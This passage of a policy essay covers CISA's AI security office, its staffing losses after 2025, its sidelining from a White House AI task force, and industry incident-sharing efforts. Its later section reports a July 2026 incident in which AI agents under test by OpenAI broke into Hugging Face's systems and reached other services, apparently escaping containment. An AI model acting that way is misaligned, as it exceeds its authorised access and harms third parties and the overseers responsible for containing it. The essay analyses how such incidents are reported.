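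CISA would recruit new staff through several routes, including the Cyber Talent Management System, a Department of Homeland Security personnel system for cybersecurity jobs with its own rules on pay and on assessing candidates. This flexibility is useful because CISA competes with technology companies for the same people. However, the Roadmap sets no target for the number of recruits and no date for hiring them.

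The right balance between training and recruitment depends partly on how different AI is from other software. If Spring and Bawa are right that AI testing belongs within ordinary software testing, CISA could meet much of its need by teaching its existing testers about AI. It would still need some specialists, because a tester who has just finished a course may not be able to tell whether a model's odd behaviour comes from its training data or from the program around it.

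### What happened to the plan

CISA was about to enlarge Einstein's team when the Trump administration took office. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA's chief AI officer resigned last month* reports that the agency was hiring about five people, and that the layoffs and federal hiring freeze of early 2025 stopped the effort. Five people might have been a large addition to an office only six months old.

Einstein resigned in February 2025. She was classed as a probationary employee, a status that usually applies to people new to a federal post and gives them less protection against dismissal. One person, whom Nextgov/FCW did not name, said she left voluntarily amid the changes at the agency but gave no more specific motive. Einstein had turned down the administration's deferred resignation offer, which let employees agree to leave but stay on the payroll for some months. CISA never placed her on administrative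 leave.

When Nextgov/FCW asked about the AI office, a CISA spokesperson replied that "talented and dedicated experts across the agency" were working on the issue. Einstein's own plan was to make knowledge of AI so widespread that nobody needed a special office, which is the situation the reply seems to describe. But she had allowed up to ten years for that and was still recruiting when the hiring stopped, so she evidently didn't think CISA had reached that point.

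The departures since then make the spokesperson's answer harder to accept. Axios reported in 2026 that CISA had lost roughly a third of its workforce since the beginning of 2025. Cybersecurity Dive reported that more than a thousand people had left, including many of the agency's main experts in areas such as AI security. The Roadmap had promised a workforce that CISA "hires, trains, and retains", and it failed most clearly on retention.

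The administration's explanations for the cuts had little to do with AI. In its May 2025 budget request, the White House said it wanted CISA to return to its core mission and accused the agency of putting censorship ahead of protecting critical systems, a complaint about its earlier work on misinformation. CISA's spokesperson cited "responsible stewardship of taxpayer dollars". A source familiar with the president's thinking gave Axios a more personal reason, which was that Trump associates CISA with Chris Krebs, its former director, who vouched for the security of the 2020 election. Einstein's team therefore seems to have been cut because of a wider dispute, and nothing in these explanations suggests that anyone had judged its work to be poor.

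CISA is hiring again. Geller (2026), in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, reported in September that the agency was preparing to bring in roughly 250 people. Sabin (2026), in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*, reported that by late November about 400 candidates were going through hiring or security clearance, and that the agency planned at least 600 more hires. If all of them arrive, CISA will have replaced about as many people as it lost, but replacing their knowledge and industry contacts will take longer.

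The agency is also looking for generalists. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, wants infrastructure experts who "can pivot from day to day", Geller (2026) reported in *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*. This is reasonable when resources are limited, since one adviser can help a hospital one day and a water company the next. Einstein also wanted knowledge of AI to spread beyond specialists, but she was building a specialist team at the same time, and generalists may still need specialists to write the AI advice they pass on.

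### CISA's place in the current plans

Formally, CISA still has a good deal of AI work. President Trump's 2026 executive order on AI security directs it to help other agencies protect their networks with AI, and to help give rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities access to AI tools for defence. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says CISA also shares responsibility with the Treasury and the National Security Agency for setting up classified tests of advanced models. Andersen told a conference that anyone could search the order for CISA's name and "see us all over" it, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

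The agency has been much less visible in the administration's next project. On 4 October 2026 Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Its job includes coordinating the government's dealings with critical infrastructure organisations and AI companies (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). CISA has done much of that work since its creation. The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), but at the start of November CISA was still missing from public discussion of the group. Experts told Geller that the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without CISA (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

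The White House says it is taking a "whole-of-government approach" to cybersecurity and cites the task force as evidence that the subject is a priority. Jay Clayton, who leads the task force and is director of national intelligence, has also become acting national cyber director. Sabin quotes a senior official who explains that he holds both jobs because they overlap. That is a fair argument for putting one person in charge, and CISA may be contributing in private, but a water company still needs to know which part of the government to call.

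CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since Trump returned to office, which makes it harder for the agency to claim that role. Trump nominated Mike LoSapio of the software company Palantir in November, but some senators from both parties oppose the nomination. CISA supports it and says that LoSapio has the technical expertise and leadership the agency needs.

### Why she looked to industry

Einstein told the Black Hat audience that "CISA only succeeds through partnerships" because private companies own more than 80% of US critical infrastructure. As a result, CISA learns about many attacks only if the victim decides to report them.

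She also said that some organisations didn't realise they had any responsibility for this, and that technology providers should help their customers become secure. TechInformed quotes a qualification from Bob Flores, a former CIA chief technology officer who spoke at the same event. He said that every supplier is a partner but also a source of vulnerabilities, and that the two sides have to secure whatever connects them. The CrowdStrike outage had just illustrated this by hitting companies that had trusted a supplier to protect them.

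Einstein wanted AI companies to learn how to share information about incidents before a crisis forced them to. During an attack, a company may not know whom to call, which details would help others, or what its lawyers will let it disclose. Working this out can take days, during which the same attacker may reach other victims.

CISA prepared for this through JCDC.AI, an AI group within the JCDC, its partnership with companies. In the Roadmap, CISA tasked the group with bringing companies together to address threats to AI systems. The group would also look into joint planning between AI providers and infrastructure operators, who might otherwise not speak to each other until an emergency.

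The JCDC held two tabletop exercises in 2024. Einstein worked on the first, which Microsoft hosted in Reston, Virginia, in June. Participants discussed how they would respond to an attack involving an AI system. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, hosted the second in San Francisco in September, with a scenario set in the financial sector.

CISA drew on both government and industry for the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which explains what companies can voluntarily tell CISA about an AI incident or vulnerability and what CISA will do with the information. CISA published it in January 2025, days before the change of administration and about a month before Einstein resigned, so she had almost no time to get companies into the habit of using it.

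Exercises like these are good for exposing practical gaps, such as a missing phone number or two companies that each expect the other to warn customers. They are less useful for predicting how a company will behave when disclosure could cost it money or lead to a lawsuit, because being candid in a discussion carries no such risk.

### Did anyone use these channels in July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The JCDC had been preparing for this kind of event, and both companies were in the industry it wanted to involve. There is no public sign that either company used the JCDC or the playbook.

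The companies did share information, mostly by other routes. Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion, disclosed it publicly and reported it to law enforcement, without naming the agencies. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible. It worked with Hugging Face on the investigation and notified the maker of the software whose flaw the agents had exploited, as well as the owners of other services the agents had reached. Its statement named the security company CrowdStrike and the research groups METR and Redwood Research as outside helpers, but did not mention CISA.

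How the federal government found out is less clear. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, received a briefing, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. For *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, Combs (2026) asked whether OpenAI had informed federal authorities. The FBI declined to comment, and neither OpenAI nor the White House cyber office had replied by publication. A Republican and a Democrat in Congress also had to request a briefing, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that OpenAI's latest reply did not name any government agency with which the company had shared information.

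CISA may still have been involved, since companies can share information with the agency confidentially and may have good reasons not to publicize it. But OpenAI could have mentioned such contact when a congressman asked about it directly, and doing so would have reflected well on the company.

The timing is more troubling than the choice of channel. OpenAI said that its security team discovered the activity internally. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the team discovered it only after someone had notified the FBI. Both could be true, since the team could have found the activity on its own, but late. According to Casar, OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, and the tests continued each time. Better reporting procedures alone would probably not have helped at that stage,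 because a company can't share a warning it hasn't understood.

Einstein's remedy also fits this case imperfectly because rehearsal helps a company that wants to report an incident but doesn't know how. OpenAI held useful information but was also the source of the attack, and a company in that position has reasons to speak to its lawyers first, even if it has rehearsed.

CISA's condition in 2026 may have made matters worse. Before the break-in, an industry source told Axios that the staff cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with. A new centre for sharing AI security information, which the White House had ordered in 2025, was still under discussion in February 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). A company that had learned who its contacts were at the 2024 exercises might well have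 found them gone two years later.

Several proposals since then go beyond voluntary sharing. Casar has called for a law requiring companies to disclose security incidents. In November the White House task force discussed how to get infrastructure providers to describe attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Legal protection would make it easier for companies to report attacks, but if it were too broad it could also shield careless ones.

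A report in August proposed making AI a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency. Johnson (2026) explains in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that the designation would give the industry access to more federal services and resources. It would also give AI companies a designated agency to call. CISA is separately finalising a regulation on incident reporting. In a case like Hugging Face's, much would depend on whether the rules covered an AI developer whose own tests had damaged someone else's systems, as well as the company attacked.
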